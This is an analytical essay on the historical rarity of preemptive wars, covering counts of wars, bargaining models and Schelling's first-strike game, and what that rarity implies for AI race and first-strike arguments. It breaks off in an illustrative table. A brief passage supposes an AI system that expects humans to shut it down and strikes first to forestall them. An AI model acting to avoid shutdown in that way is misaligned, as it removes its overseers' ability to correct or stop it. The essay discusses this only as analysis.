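# The rarity of preemptive wars and what it implies for AI first-strike arguments

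## What preemption is, and why its rarity matters for arguments about AI

A preemptive war is one that a side starts because it expects the enemy to attack within days or weeks and wants to strike first. A central fear of nuclear strategists during the Cold War was that in a crisis either superpower might launch its weapons merely because it expected the other to launch first. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now raise a similar fear about states that compete to build advanced AI, armed forces that come to rely on it, and AI systems themselves.

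Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, noted in 2014 that a first strike often looks tempting in theory, yet history offers few examples of states giving in to the temptation. The best-known count, which the political scientist Dan Reiter published in 1995, lists only three preemptive wars since 1815.

The implications for AI depend on why preemptive wars are so rare. Perhaps the conditions that make preemption worthwhile seldom arise. If so, a technology that created those conditions could make preemptive war much more common, and its past rarity would offer little reassurance. Or perhaps the conditions arise fairly often, but leaders hold back because they fear war more than they fear letting the other side strike first. Some of that restraint might then survive a change in weapons, at least as long as people make the decisions.

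### Preemptive, preventive and anticipatory attack

*Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the United States Air Force, defines most of the relevant terms. A state's attack is preemptive if the state makes it because it expects the enemy to strike within days or weeks and thinks it better to strike first than to be struck first. RAND counts an attack as preemptive even if the attacker hopes only to suffer less damage than it otherwise would. The usual example of preemption is Israel's surprise air attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War.

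A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger when the rival is not about to attack. In 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, because Israel feared the weapons that Iraq might later build. A government that preempts cares about who strikes first, whereas one that attacks preventively prefers to fight now because it expects to fight later on worse terms.

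Preemption and prevention call for different knowledge. A leader considering preemption can study weapons the enemy already has, but it is harder to tell whether the enemy means to use them, since visible preparations do not always reflect a decision to attack. A leader considering prevention has to forecast the balance of power years ahead, and usually infers the rival's hostility from general beliefs about its regime, ideology or geography. This leader does not need to be certain of an attack, since, as RAND notes, it may be enough to think that the rival might attack one day and that the result would be intolerable.

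RAND also explains why imminence matters to the definition of preemption. Deterrence and diplomacy have little time to avert an attack that is days away, whereas much may change before an attack that is years away, and the state that fears it can usually wait and preempt later. The US Department of Defense's official dictionary went further and required "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack was imminent. RAND considers this too strict for most analysis. If a state thinks an attack is likely, without being sure, and strikes to get in first, it has acted preemptively, whether or not a court would accept the justification.

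The definition of prevention is less settled. RAND reserves the word for cases in which the attacker fears a later attack on itself, while other scholars also include wars that a declining state fights to protect its position. The wider meaning suits the AI debate better, because much of the fear there concerns domination by a rival that might never need to attack. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, the strategist Colin Gray (2007) also distinguishes a weaker case, "precautionary" war, in which the attacker has no strong conviction that a threat is forming but suspects that one might emerge. An attack on an AI programme whose results nobody could forecast might belong in that category.

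RAND uses the term "anticipatory attack" for both preemptive and preventive attacks. It treats them as two ends of a spectrum, since in both a state takes the offensive for defensive reasons. The term does not cover plain opportunism, so RAND excludes Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which was meant to keep the US Navy from interfering with Japan's planned conquest of Southeast Asia.

Many cases fall between preemption and preventive war. In 1981, Israel's leaders believed they faced a distant danger but had only a short time to remove it. They hurried as if preempting an attack, though their motive was preventive. A deadline for acting therefore doesn't prove that an attack was preemptive, which depends on whether the attacker expected to be attacked soon.

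### The attacker's belief and the attacker's words

The attacker's belief therefore determines whether a war is preemptive, even if that belief is false. If a government mistakes an exercise for the start of an invasion and strikes first, its attack is preemptive. If a government attacks for territory and later learns that its victim was about to attack it, the war is still not preemptive. RAND, discussing Germany's exaggerated estimates of Russian growth before 1914, argues more generally that facts affect decisions for war only through perceptions. Gray, however, describes preemption as a response to an attack that is under way or "very credibly imminent", after the enemy has already decided on war. Taken strictly, that would exclude a war started by a false alarm, which is the kind that Cold War strategists worried about.

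The belief test is hard to apply because it requires evidence of what leaders thought in the days before they attacked, and leaders often have several motives at once. Gray finds it difficult to name wars in which prevention was not one of the motives. A researcher who counts preemptive wars must therefore decide how much of the motive has to be fear of an imminent attack, and researchers can reach different totals from the same documents.

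What governments say in public is a poor guide to whether an attack is preemptive. On the eve of its invasion of Poland in 1939, Germany staged a fake Polish raid on its own border to make the invasion look defensive. More often, governments simply call a preventive attack preemptive. They have good reason to do so because, according to RAND, international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one, so a preventive attack does more political damage to the government that launches it. Gray disputes the legal point and thinks preventive action "legal enough".

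After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used "preemption" more broadly than the traditional definition allows. President George W. Bush's 2002 policy promised that the country would "act preemptively" if necessary, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The traditional definition requires an expectation about when the attack will come. The US and British governments then described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption. RAND classifies it as preventive, because the allies apparently could have waited and still preempted any Iraqi attack. Gray suspects that some of the misuse of the word was deliberate. Anyone who counted wars by their official descriptions would count far too many as preemptive.

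### First-strike advantage and crisis stability

A first-strike advantage is how much better a side does in a war if it strikes first than if its enemy does. It compares two wars rather than war with peace, so a state can have a large first-strike advantage and still end up far worse off by striking than it would have been with no war at all. This partly explains Levy's puzzle.

The advantage of striking first therefore matters only to the extent that war is likely anyway. RAND gives the example of a state that would gain from striking first if war came, but sees only an even chance that the enemy is determined to attack. Its first strike is as likely to make matters worse as better. RAND also counts the reaction of other governments, opinion at home and the leaders' own moral scruples, so political leaders may reject a strike that makes military sense.

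Nuclear weapons made the problem acute. In the 1950s the United States relied on bombers to deter the Soviet Union, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that those based near Soviet territory were a tempting target. In a crisis, Soviet leaders who expected an American attack might try to limit the damage by destroying the bombers on the ground. The remedy was a secure second strike, the ability to absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. An enemy that cannot destroy the retaliatory force has little to gain by attacking it. Both superpowers eventually acquired this ability, chiefly by putting missiles in hardened silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines.

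Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. It is stronger when both sides have a secure second strike. Weapons that can destroy the other side's nuclear forces weaken it, because they tempt their owner to use them and give the other side a reason to fire its own missiles before it loses them. Leaders act on their estimates of these capabilities, so a crisis can become unstable because a government fears a capability its rival doesn't have.

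States also act in ways that prevent such situations. RAND observes that they tend to avoid openly threatening an enemy that could cripple them by striking first. Leaders who do plan aggression try to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. Both habits deprive a potential preemptor of the warning it would act on. Preemptive wars may therefore be rare partly because of what potential targets do long before anyone has to decide whether to strike, and counting wars cannot separate this effect from restraint at the last moment.

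### Three arguments about AI

The arguments about AI concern systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence is in dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

One argument is that states would attack a rival that was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write that governments that feared for their country's survival if the United States gained such an advantage might be tempted to attack it first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

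A different argument is that military AI would make striking first advantageous in a crisis. AI might find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make possible a nearly impenetrable missile defence. Either would deprive the enemy of a secure second strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that such worries, even if unjustified, could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

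In the last argument, AI systems are themselves parties to the conflict. People might fear that an AI system was about to gain the upper hand, and the system might expect them to try to shut it down. According to Rendall and colleagues, both might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

The claim that states would attack a rival's AI programme is mainly about prevention, because the attacker expects the rival to become too strong rather than to strike soon. A count of preemptive wars therefore does not test the claim directly. Most people who write about the danger describe it as preventive. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as a question of preventive war. The best-known proposal in the field is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime that Hendrycks,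 Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base on the expectation that states would sabotage any rival's bid for an AI monopoly. A critical essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes MAIM as relying on threats of preventive war.

Reiter's three wars therefore do not answer this argument, because preventive wars could be frequent even if preemptive wars were almost unknown. RAND judges preventive wars to be far more common than preemptive ones, though still relatively infrequent. The relevant evidence is how often states have attacked to stop a rival's rise, and how often they had the chance but did not. Opinion on the AI case is divided. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates of how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

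The line between preemptive and preventive motives can blur when AI progress is very fast. If a government believed that a rival was weeks away from a breakthrough and would use its new power at once, it would be expecting an attack soon, and its own strike would be partly preemptive and partly preventive. The language of the debate also blurs the line. The introduction to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, reports Karl Mueller's warning that fear of an approaching AI-enabled disarming strike could motivate "preventive action", and Miles Brundage's warning that a state in that position may feel an "imperative to strike first". An attack to keep a rival from getting the capability is preventive, even if "strike first" suggests preemption. Once the rival has the capability and the government expects it to be used in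 a crisis that has already begun, the same fear can produce a preemptive attack.

The argument about military AI concerns that later situation, so the record of preemptive wars is the right evidence for judging it. If states have seldom struck first out of fear of an imminent attack, even when they saw an advantage in doing so, that counts against the prediction that a new source of advantage will make them do it. How much it counts depends on whether AI would give leaders a larger advantage from striking first, or less time to think, than leaders had in the past.

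The distinction between prevention and preemption also applies when an AI system is one of the parties. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people could stop a hostile system only before it became superintelligent, so an early shutdown by humans would be preventive. A system that expected the shutdown within hours and acted to forestall it would be preempting. But people made every decision in the historical record, and they had reputations, allies and lives to lose. An AI system might not weigh any of these as they did.

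## How large a first-strike advantage must be to cause war

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union could go to war in the same way, only because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. He first raised the question in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), where he asked whether two fully rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other.

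### Schelling's game

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to strike or wait without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **A strikes** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both countries like peace best, but A should strike if it is sure that B will, since it then gets 3 rather than 0. When A is unsure, its choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to a strike by B. Waiting is worth 10(1 − q) on average and striking is worth 7(1 − q) + 3q, so A does better by striking only if q is above 50%. If hitting an unready opponent were worth 9 instead of 7, A would do better by striking once q passed 25%. If a surprise strike were worth more than 10, A would gain by striking even if it were sure that B would not.

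The threshold also depends on how badly A suffers if it waits and B strikes. If A could absorb B's attack and come out with 2 instead of the 0 in the table, with the other payoffs unchanged, striking would pay only if q were above 75%. If A came out with 3, as well off as if both had struck, fear alone could never make a strike worthwhile. A secure second strike raises its owner's threshold in this way.

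In Schelling's model, the chance that each country attacks either stays at its starting level or jumps to certainty, so small fears do not gradually build into war. Each country has a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through accident, irrationality or misjudgement. If that chance is 20% for both, the payoffs in the table make waiting worth 8 to A and striking worth 6.2, so A waits. B reasons the same way and waits too. Neither has a new reason to fear attack, and the chance of an attack by each remains 20%. If B's chance of a mistaken attack were above 50%, A would strike, and B would foresee this and strike too.

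A country's ability to surprise its enemy can hurt it in this game. Suppose B has a 60% chance of attacking by mistake. Waiting is worth 4 to A and striking is worth 4.6, so A will strike. B knows this and strikes as well, which leaves each of them with 3. If A could not surprise B, striking would bring it only 3, so it would wait and could expect 4. Schelling concluded that a country in A's position should visibly reduce its ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pay to improve its enemy's alert system.

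Schelling did find that fears can compound through imperfect warning systems. A government that sets its system to react to fainter signs is less likely to miss a real attack, but more likely to launch its own attack on a false alarm. If one country grows more afraid and makes its system more sensitive, the other is in greater danger of a mistaken attack and may respond in the same way. These adjustments may accelerate or settle down. Even if they settle down, both countries end up in more danger than if they had agreed on less sensitive systems.

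Both countries in the table would keep the peace if each could trust the other to do so. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) finds it far-fetched that two governments would fail to coordinate on peace if that were their only problem, since they can talk to each other. He also cites the political scientist Robert Powell's argument that Schelling's spiral does not arise between rational adversaries. In Fearon's view, a first-strike advantage causes war by itself only if it is so large that, whatever settlement they reach, one side will still want to attack.

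### Fearon's condition

Fearon starts from the fact that war brings losses even to the winner. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would suffer losses worth 0.15 from the fighting, whether it won or not. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to each side. Any division that gives A between 0.35 and 0.65 leaves both better off than war. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Under broad conditions such a range exists whenever war brings such losses, so a theory of war has to explain why states fail to settle within it.

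A first-strike advantage might cause war because neither side can trust the other to keep a settlement. Fearon compares two states in this position to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings, which keeps people honest in many conflicts, doesn't help here because someone killed in an ambush can't retaliate.

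Let F be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and S its chance of winning if B strikes first. Let cA and cB be the costs of war to each side. Striking first is worth F − cA to A, so A will keep a settlement only if it gives A at least that much. B's chance of winning when B strikes first is 1 − S, so striking first is worth 1 − S − cB to B. B will therefore keep a settlement only if A's share is no more than S + cB. Some share satisfies both sides only if F − cA is no greater than S + cB, which is the same as:

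F − S ≤ cA + cB

So peace is possible if A's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when B strikes first by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war. The table below shows some examples.

| A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Cost to each side | Least that A accepts | Most that B lets A have | Can a deal last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Yes |
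| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |

If the side that strikes first has a 0.95 chance of winning, the other has a 0.05 chance, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, each side needs a share of at least 0.80 to refrain from attacking. No agreement can give both sides that much, because the shares add up to 1. Both would prefer an equal split to a war that they entered at the same moment, which would be worth about 0.35 to each, but either could expect 0.80 from breaking the agreement and striking first. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.5 instead, each needs only 0.45, so a deal is possible even though whoever strikes first is still almost sure to win.

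Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is at stake, so a war over something trivial counts as very costly even if it does little damage. F and S are a state's probabilities of winning if it strikes first or second, so the gap between them cannot exceed 1. If the two sides' costs add up to the value of the entire stake, some settlement can last even when striking first guarantees victory.

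### Why a disarming strike is different

Fearon gives each side a single cost of war, but that cost enters his condition only through the payoff from attacking. The relevant cost is therefore the one a side bears in a war it starts by striking first. The losses of a country that waits and is struck first do not deter its attacker.

A disarming strike matters so much because it changes both parts of the condition. It destroys the weapons the victim would have used to retaliate, which raises the attacker's chance of winning and lowers the attacker's cost. In the last row of the table, a deal can survive because war costs each side 0.5. If a successful first strike reduced the attacker's cost to 0.1, each side would need 0.85 to refrain from attacking, and no deal could last, however large the victim's losses. The argument that military AI could make crises more dangerous depends on a change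 of this kind.

Reducing the losses from attacking does not have the same effect on its own. If striking first reduces a country's losses without improving its odds of winning, F equals S. The bargaining range narrows, but some settlement can always last as long as war involves any losses. Fearon also considers weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. These can widen the bargaining range, because states that care most about survival will be more afraid to fight, even though military planners might regard such weapons as favouring the offensive.

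If only one side can disarm the other, peace may be possible only on terms close to surrender. Suppose that A, by striking first, would win with a probability of 0.95 at a cost of 0.05. B would have only an even chance if it struck first, at a cost of 0.9 because A could still retaliate. A's chance of winning is therefore 0.45 higher if it strikes first than if B does. This gap is well below the summed costs of 0.95, so the condition for peace is met. But A will accept no less than 0.90 of the territory, and B would rather give up all of it than attack.

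### How smaller advantages contribute to war

Fearon doubts that the extreme case, in which no settlement could last, explains actual wars. If that were so, each side would want to attack as soon as the weapons existed, whatever the state of diplomacy. He does not find European leaders reasoning this way even in 1914, when they apparently thought striking first gave a very large advantage. He notes that they had already lived at peace with the same military technology.

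He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the bargaining range. In the table, the range runs from 0.35 to 0.65 when striking first makes no difference. It shrinks by two-thirds when A's chance of winning is 0.60 if it strikes first and 0.40 if it strikes second. A deal is still possible, but the narrower range leaves much less room for mistakes.

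Suppose each side overrates its own chance of winning by 0.1. If striking first makes no difference, A will insist on at least 0.45 and B will concede up to 0.55, so they can still agree. If the true chance of winning is 0.60 for the side that strikes first and 0.40 for the side that is struck, the same overconfidence leads A to insist on 0.55 while B will concede only 0.45. Neither the first-strike advantage nor the overconfidence is large enough to cause war alone, but together they leave no deal that both sides would accept. A first-strike advantage can also rule out a deal when the disputed territory is hard to divide, even if neither side is overconfident. If the only natural border would give A 0.40, both sides would accept it when striking first makes no difference, but A would reject it under the 0.60 and 0.40 chances.

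The value of surprise also makes mistakes about the odds of winning harder to correct. States could in principle show each other their strength and settle accordingly, but a government that reveals its plans may lose the advantage of striking first. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt and had no reason to believe Japanese claims about its quality. Japan could have explained how it meant to win, but that might have made winning less likely.

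### A separate condition for preventive war

A state that attacks preventively is responding to a different commitment problem. Branislav Slantchev (2014) models it with two rounds of bargaining in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*. States A and B divide a territory today and again tomorrow, and holding all of it is worth 1 each day. A war on either day settles the dispute permanently. A is in decline, so its chance of winning a war falls from H today to L tomorrow.

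If A fights today, it can expect 2H − cA, since the winner holds the territory on both days and A pays for the war once. If A waits, the best it can get today is the whole territory, worth 1. Tomorrow it can expect no more than L + cB, because B would rather fight than concede more than that. B can promise a better deal today, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. A therefore attacks today if 2H − cA is greater than 1 + L + cB, or:

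(H − L) − (1 − H) > cA + cB

The term H − L is the fall in A's chance of winning. To compensate A for this fall, B can hand over today at most 1 − H beyond the share A would expect to win by fighting. War follows if the fall exceeds 1 − H by more than the summed costs of war.

Slantchev gives A a 3/4 chance of winning today and a 1/3 chance tomorrow. The left side of the condition is then 1/6, or about 0.17. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, A expects 1.45 from fighting and at most 1.38 from waiting, so it attacks. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, A expects 1.35 from fighting and may get as much as 1.48 from waiting, so peace is possible. A does not expect B to attack on either day; as Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later.

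The costs of war do less to prevent it if the decline is permanent. Fearon's model has no final round, and he assumes that the stronger state will take whatever it can get without a fight. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and 0.4 in every later year, each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, and a war costs A 4. If holding the whole territory this year is worth 1, holding it forever is worth 10. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 to A. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole territory this year, worth 1. After that, a war would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0 to A, so B can demand everything and A will yield. A does better by attacking now, even though the war costs it two-fifths of the territory's total value.

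The high cost of war discourages A from fighting now, but it would also let B exploit A later, so it restrains A much less than it otherwise would. No such offset exists in the preemptive case. At that cost, a first-strike gap of 0.2 would not come close to causing war, whereas a lasting fall of 0.2 in A's chances of winning is enough. This helps to explain Fearon's judgement that preventive motives have been more common than preemptive ones, though he thinks they usually work together with other causes, by making a government more willing to risk war.

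Powell (2006) argues that both kinds of war nevertheless result from large, rapid shifts in power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that in preemption, a state that does not strike first when it can lets the advantage pass to its opponent. This shift takes place over hours or days rather than years.

A rising state may also foresee the danger of attack and avoid it. New weapons take time to build, as the political scientists Debs and Monteiro point out, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. If a stronger rival can see the programme and attack before it is finished, the rising state may decide not to begin. The commitment problem then never arises, so preventive war depends partly on how well a state can hide what it is building.

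### Jervis and the security dilemma

In Fearon's model, states fully understand each other's motives, but Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) considers states that cannot be sure of them. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Before 1914, for example, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off German trade. A country that only wants to keep what it has may alarm its neighbours, who may arm against it or attack it in the mistaken belief that it is aggressive.

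Jervis helps explain why A might think B likely to strike, which Schelling's game takes as given. He argues that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending. Leaders who believe that attacking is easier also expect wars to be short, with few losses, and are quicker to treat ambiguous evidence as a sign of hostility. The belief can thus make striking first seem more advantageous and an enemy attack seem more likely. Jervis quotes Bismarck, who called preventive war "suicide from fear of death". Yet Bismarck also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment.

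The dilemma is milder when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis compared land-based nuclear missiles with those on submarines. Land-based missiles could retaliate against cities, but they could also destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so a rival could not easily tell what their owner intended. Submarine missiles were less threatening, since they were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. A country could build more of them without giving its rival a reason to respond.

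States are also harder to destroy than people, and Jervis considers this one of the main reasons international life is not more violent. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on a guess, whereas Schelling's householder may be dead before he can respond.

Fearon objects that most arguments from the security dilemma do not explain why frightened states fail to negotiate. Two governments that merely misunderstand each other have good reason to clear up the misunderstanding. But he argues that they also have reasons to bluff about their strength and resolve, which makes their assurances hard to believe. Fearon treats uncertainty about motives as a separate cause of war from the commitment problems, though it can make them worse.

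### What the models leave out

Schelling's game and the bargaining models treat each country as a single rational decision-maker. Fearon acknowledges that real leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Slantchev adds that a ruler who expects to lose power at home may prefer to gamble on war. Such leaders have less to lose from war than their nation does, so a smaller first-strike advantage might be enough to cause one. Fearon also assumes that leaders dislike gambles that could lose them everything, with Hitler as a possible exception.

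The basic version of Fearon's condition also requires both sides to know the odds. If a rival refuses to back down, a rational government should consider that the rival may be stronger than it had thought, and lower its estimate of its own chance of winning. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis, although they often changed their minds about how willing the other side was to fight. Leaders may therefore overestimate a first-strike advantage or fail to notice one they have.

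With those reservations, the theory implies that preemptive wars should be rare as long as war brings heavy losses to the side that starts it. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short course page, gives the same reason to expect few of them, which is that first-strike advantages seldom outweigh the losses from war. But Fearon's model cannot explain leaders who knew they had a large enough advantage and still waited.

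## How many wars were preemptive

Dan Reiter's 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, disputes the idea that any spark can start a war between two states that fear each other. Reiter looked at 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Three wars met this test: the First World War (1914), China's entry into the Korean War (1950), and the Six-Day War (1967).

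Reiter's count of three depends on requiring fear of attack to be the main motive for war. Including every war in which leaders felt some fear of attack would produce a longer list, and requiring fear to be the only motive might leave no wars at all. Later writers doubt that all three of Reiter's wars meet his standard.

Levy writes that Reiter's study found three preemptive wars since 1815, while according to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, it found three in the past century. Both descriptions fit because all three wars began between 1914 and 1967, and Reiter found none in the almost one hundred years before the First World War.

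RAND also calls preemptive attacks "quite rare", though it did not count them itself. It chose its twelve case studies for their relevance to American policy and warns readers not to estimate frequencies from them. It names 1914 and 1967 as classic examples of preemption, but also lists Germany's war against Russia in 1914 among preventive wars between great powers. Germany may have had both motives, but a researcher who allows only one label per war has to choose one.

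### Why there were so few

Reiter argues that preemptive wars are rare partly because aggressors keep their plans secret, which often leaves their victims with no warning to act on. This doesn't account for the case that worried Schelling, in which neither side has an attack plan to hide.

The Carnegie Council essay argues that a government can rarely be sure that an enemy's preparations make war inevitable, and that reason applies here too. If the evidence is usually ambiguous, few leaders will pass the 50% threshold in the first version of Schelling's game, even in a tense crisis.

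Leaders who expect an attack can respond without striking first. According to RAND, they may put their forces on alert or mobilise them, especially if attacking would gain them little and better defences might still deter the enemy. When Iraqi forces moved towards Kuwait in 1994, for example, the United States rushed troops to the Persian Gulf.

Concealment and ambiguity keep some leaders from expecting an attack. Others expect one but hold back because they hope to deter the enemy or because striking first would hurt them politically. Better intelligence about an enemy's plans would therefore remove only some of the reasons preemption is rare.

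### Lindley's higher figure

A later count seems to contradict Reiter's. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006), Lindley examined 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 and concluded that 19% to 33% were preemptive or preventive. His best estimate was 29%, or about 23 wars.

Lindley, a political scientist, combined existing databases from the Correlates of War project rather than studying the motives behind each war himself. The project records wars between states that caused more than 1,000 battle casualties. One of the databases identifies which state started each war and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to change the existing order. Lindley reasoned that a state content with the existing order would rarely attack a revisionist one unless it feared what the revisionist would do, so he classified wars that began with such an attack as preemptive or preventive.

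This method cannot separate preemptive from preventive wars, because Lindley knew of no database with usable information about timing. If all three of Reiter's preemptive wars are among Lindley's 23, the other 20 would be preventive, and both counts could be correct. That split would also fit RAND's judgement that preventive wars are much more common.

The number of preemptive wars could still be higher than Lindley's total, because Lindley's rule excludes any war that a revisionist state started. Such a state may want its neighbour's territory but strike first because it believes the neighbour is about to attack. The rule could also make the total too high by including a war that a contented state started for some reason other than fear.

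One of Lindley's findings suggests that the rule captures a real difference between kinds of war. On average, the states that started preemptive or preventive wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, measured by population, industry and armed forces. Revisionist attackers had at least twice the power of their victims. Lindley interprets the weaker states' attacks as a sign of desperation. A state would probably not attack an opponent twice as strong if it felt safe leaving that opponent alone.

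### The argument that preemption is under-remembered

Some scholars think preemption is more common than it seems. Quester (2007), in *Two Hundred Years of Preemption*, argues that states have an "extensive history" of preemptive and anticipatory military action. His main example is the British attack on Copenhagen in 1807. Britain feared that Napoleon would seize the Danish fleet, demanded that Denmark hand it over, and attacked when the Danes refused. For the next century, naval officers and politicians spoke of "Copenhagening" a rival's fleet.

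Most of Quester's other examples come from the Second World War. In 1939 the Soviet Union invaded Finland. Stalin thought a stronger enemy might use Finnish territory to reach Leningrad. In April 1940 Britain and France were preparing to land in Norway. Britain mined Norwegian waters on 8 April, and Germany invaded the next day. Britain then occupied Iceland to keep Germany out. After France fell, Britain gave French naval commanders in North Africa an ultimatum. When they rejected it, Britain attacked their ships and killed about 1,300 men.

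These are real cases of states acting out of fear, but they add little to Reiter's count, for the reasons in this table.

| Attack | What the attacker feared | Why it adds no preemptive war |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 1807 | Napoleon would take the Danish fleet | It came before 1816, and Denmark was not about to attack |
| Finland, 1939 | A stronger enemy would invade through Finland | No such invasion was imminent |
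| Norway, 1940 | Britain and France would occupy Norway | Germany was already at war with both |
| Iceland, 1940 | Germany would occupy Iceland | Iceland protested but did not fight |
| French fleet, 1940 | Germany would take the ships | Britain was already at war with Germany |

Germany's invasion of Norway comes closest to preemption, and RAND also sees a preemptive element in it. The enemy's move was under way, but Germany was forestalling an operation in a neutral country, not an attack on its own territory. Reiter asked how wars begin, while Quester's examples show that fear of an enemy's next move can easily spread a war that has already begun. In Fearon's model, the costs of war make peace attractive. A government already at war bears many of those costs anyway, so they do less to discourage it from attacking another country.

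Counting wars can also miss a first strike that succeeds. RAND notes that a devastating attack may leave its victim unable or unwilling to fight back. If few people die, the attack will not appear in a list of wars. Lists of wars also leave out small raids such as the British attack on the *Caroline* in 1837, another of Quester's examples. British forces crossed to the American side of the Niagara River and destroyed the ship, which they suspected of carrying supplies to rebels in Canada.

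Another version of the argument appears in *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report by a University of Maryland researcher for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range planning office. The author's name is blacked out in the released copy. Quester taught at the same university and used many of the same examples, so the two works are not clearly independent. The report explains why political scientists have come to think that preemptive and preventive wars are rare. People do not like to admit that dictators may have acted out of fear, or to think of democracies planning to start wars.

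This might well affect which wars people remember as preemptive. It is less of a problem for Reiter, who worked through a list instead of relying on the cases that came to mind. He could still have misjudged motives, for example by dismissing a dictator's fear as an excuse. But that kind of error can't affect several of the report's examples, such as the preventive war against Hitler that Poland and France considered but never started.

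The report compares two histories of the subject, one of which calls nearly every case preventive while the other calls the same cases preemptive. Quester argues that a leader who plans for the worst may regard almost any growing threat as an attack that is bound to come. By that standard preemption is common, but mainly because the word then covers most of what Reiter and RAND call prevention.

### How much three wars out of 67 can show

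Three of the 67 wars, or 4.5%, were preemptive. With so few cases, chance could have had a large effect on this figure. If every war had the same independent probability of being preemptive, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1.5% to 12%.

The real uncertainty is greater because wars are not independent draws from a fixed process. One war often helps to cause the next, and weapons and governments changed greatly between 1816 and 1980. The interval also doesn't account for possible errors in Reiter's judgements about motive. If only the Six-Day War qualifies, the share falls to 1.5%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 8%. If Reiter overlooked three cases, it rises to 9%, with an interval of about 4% to 18%. Disagreements over a few wars can therefore change the estimate sixfold, but preemptive wars are a minority even at 18%.

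The list of wars can also change. Reiter and two colleagues published a revised list of interstate wars in 2016, covering 1816 to 2007. Adding or removing a few non-preemptive wars changes the percentage that were preemptive only slightly, but a single new preemptive war would raise Reiter's total by a third.

Preemptive wars can be a small share of all wars and still pose a considerable risk over time. Three in 165 years is one every 55 years. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one somewhere in the world during any 20-year period would be about 30%. This estimate is crude because it rests on three wars, but it shows that "almost never" describes preemptive wars' share of all wars better than their frequency over a lifetime.

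### Wars compared with crises

Reiter's percentage is the share of wars that were preemptive. Someone worried about a future crisis needs to know the chance that a crisis with strong fears of a first strike will end in a preemptive war. That chance can't be calculated from a list of wars, because the list leaves out crises that ended peacefully.

The table below uses invented numbers of crises to show how far apart the two figures can be.

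| | Restrained leaders | Rare crises |
|---|---|---|
| Wars of all kinds | 67 | 67 |
| Preemptive wars | 3 | 3 |
| Preemptive share of all wars | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Crises with strong first-strike fears | 300 | 6 |
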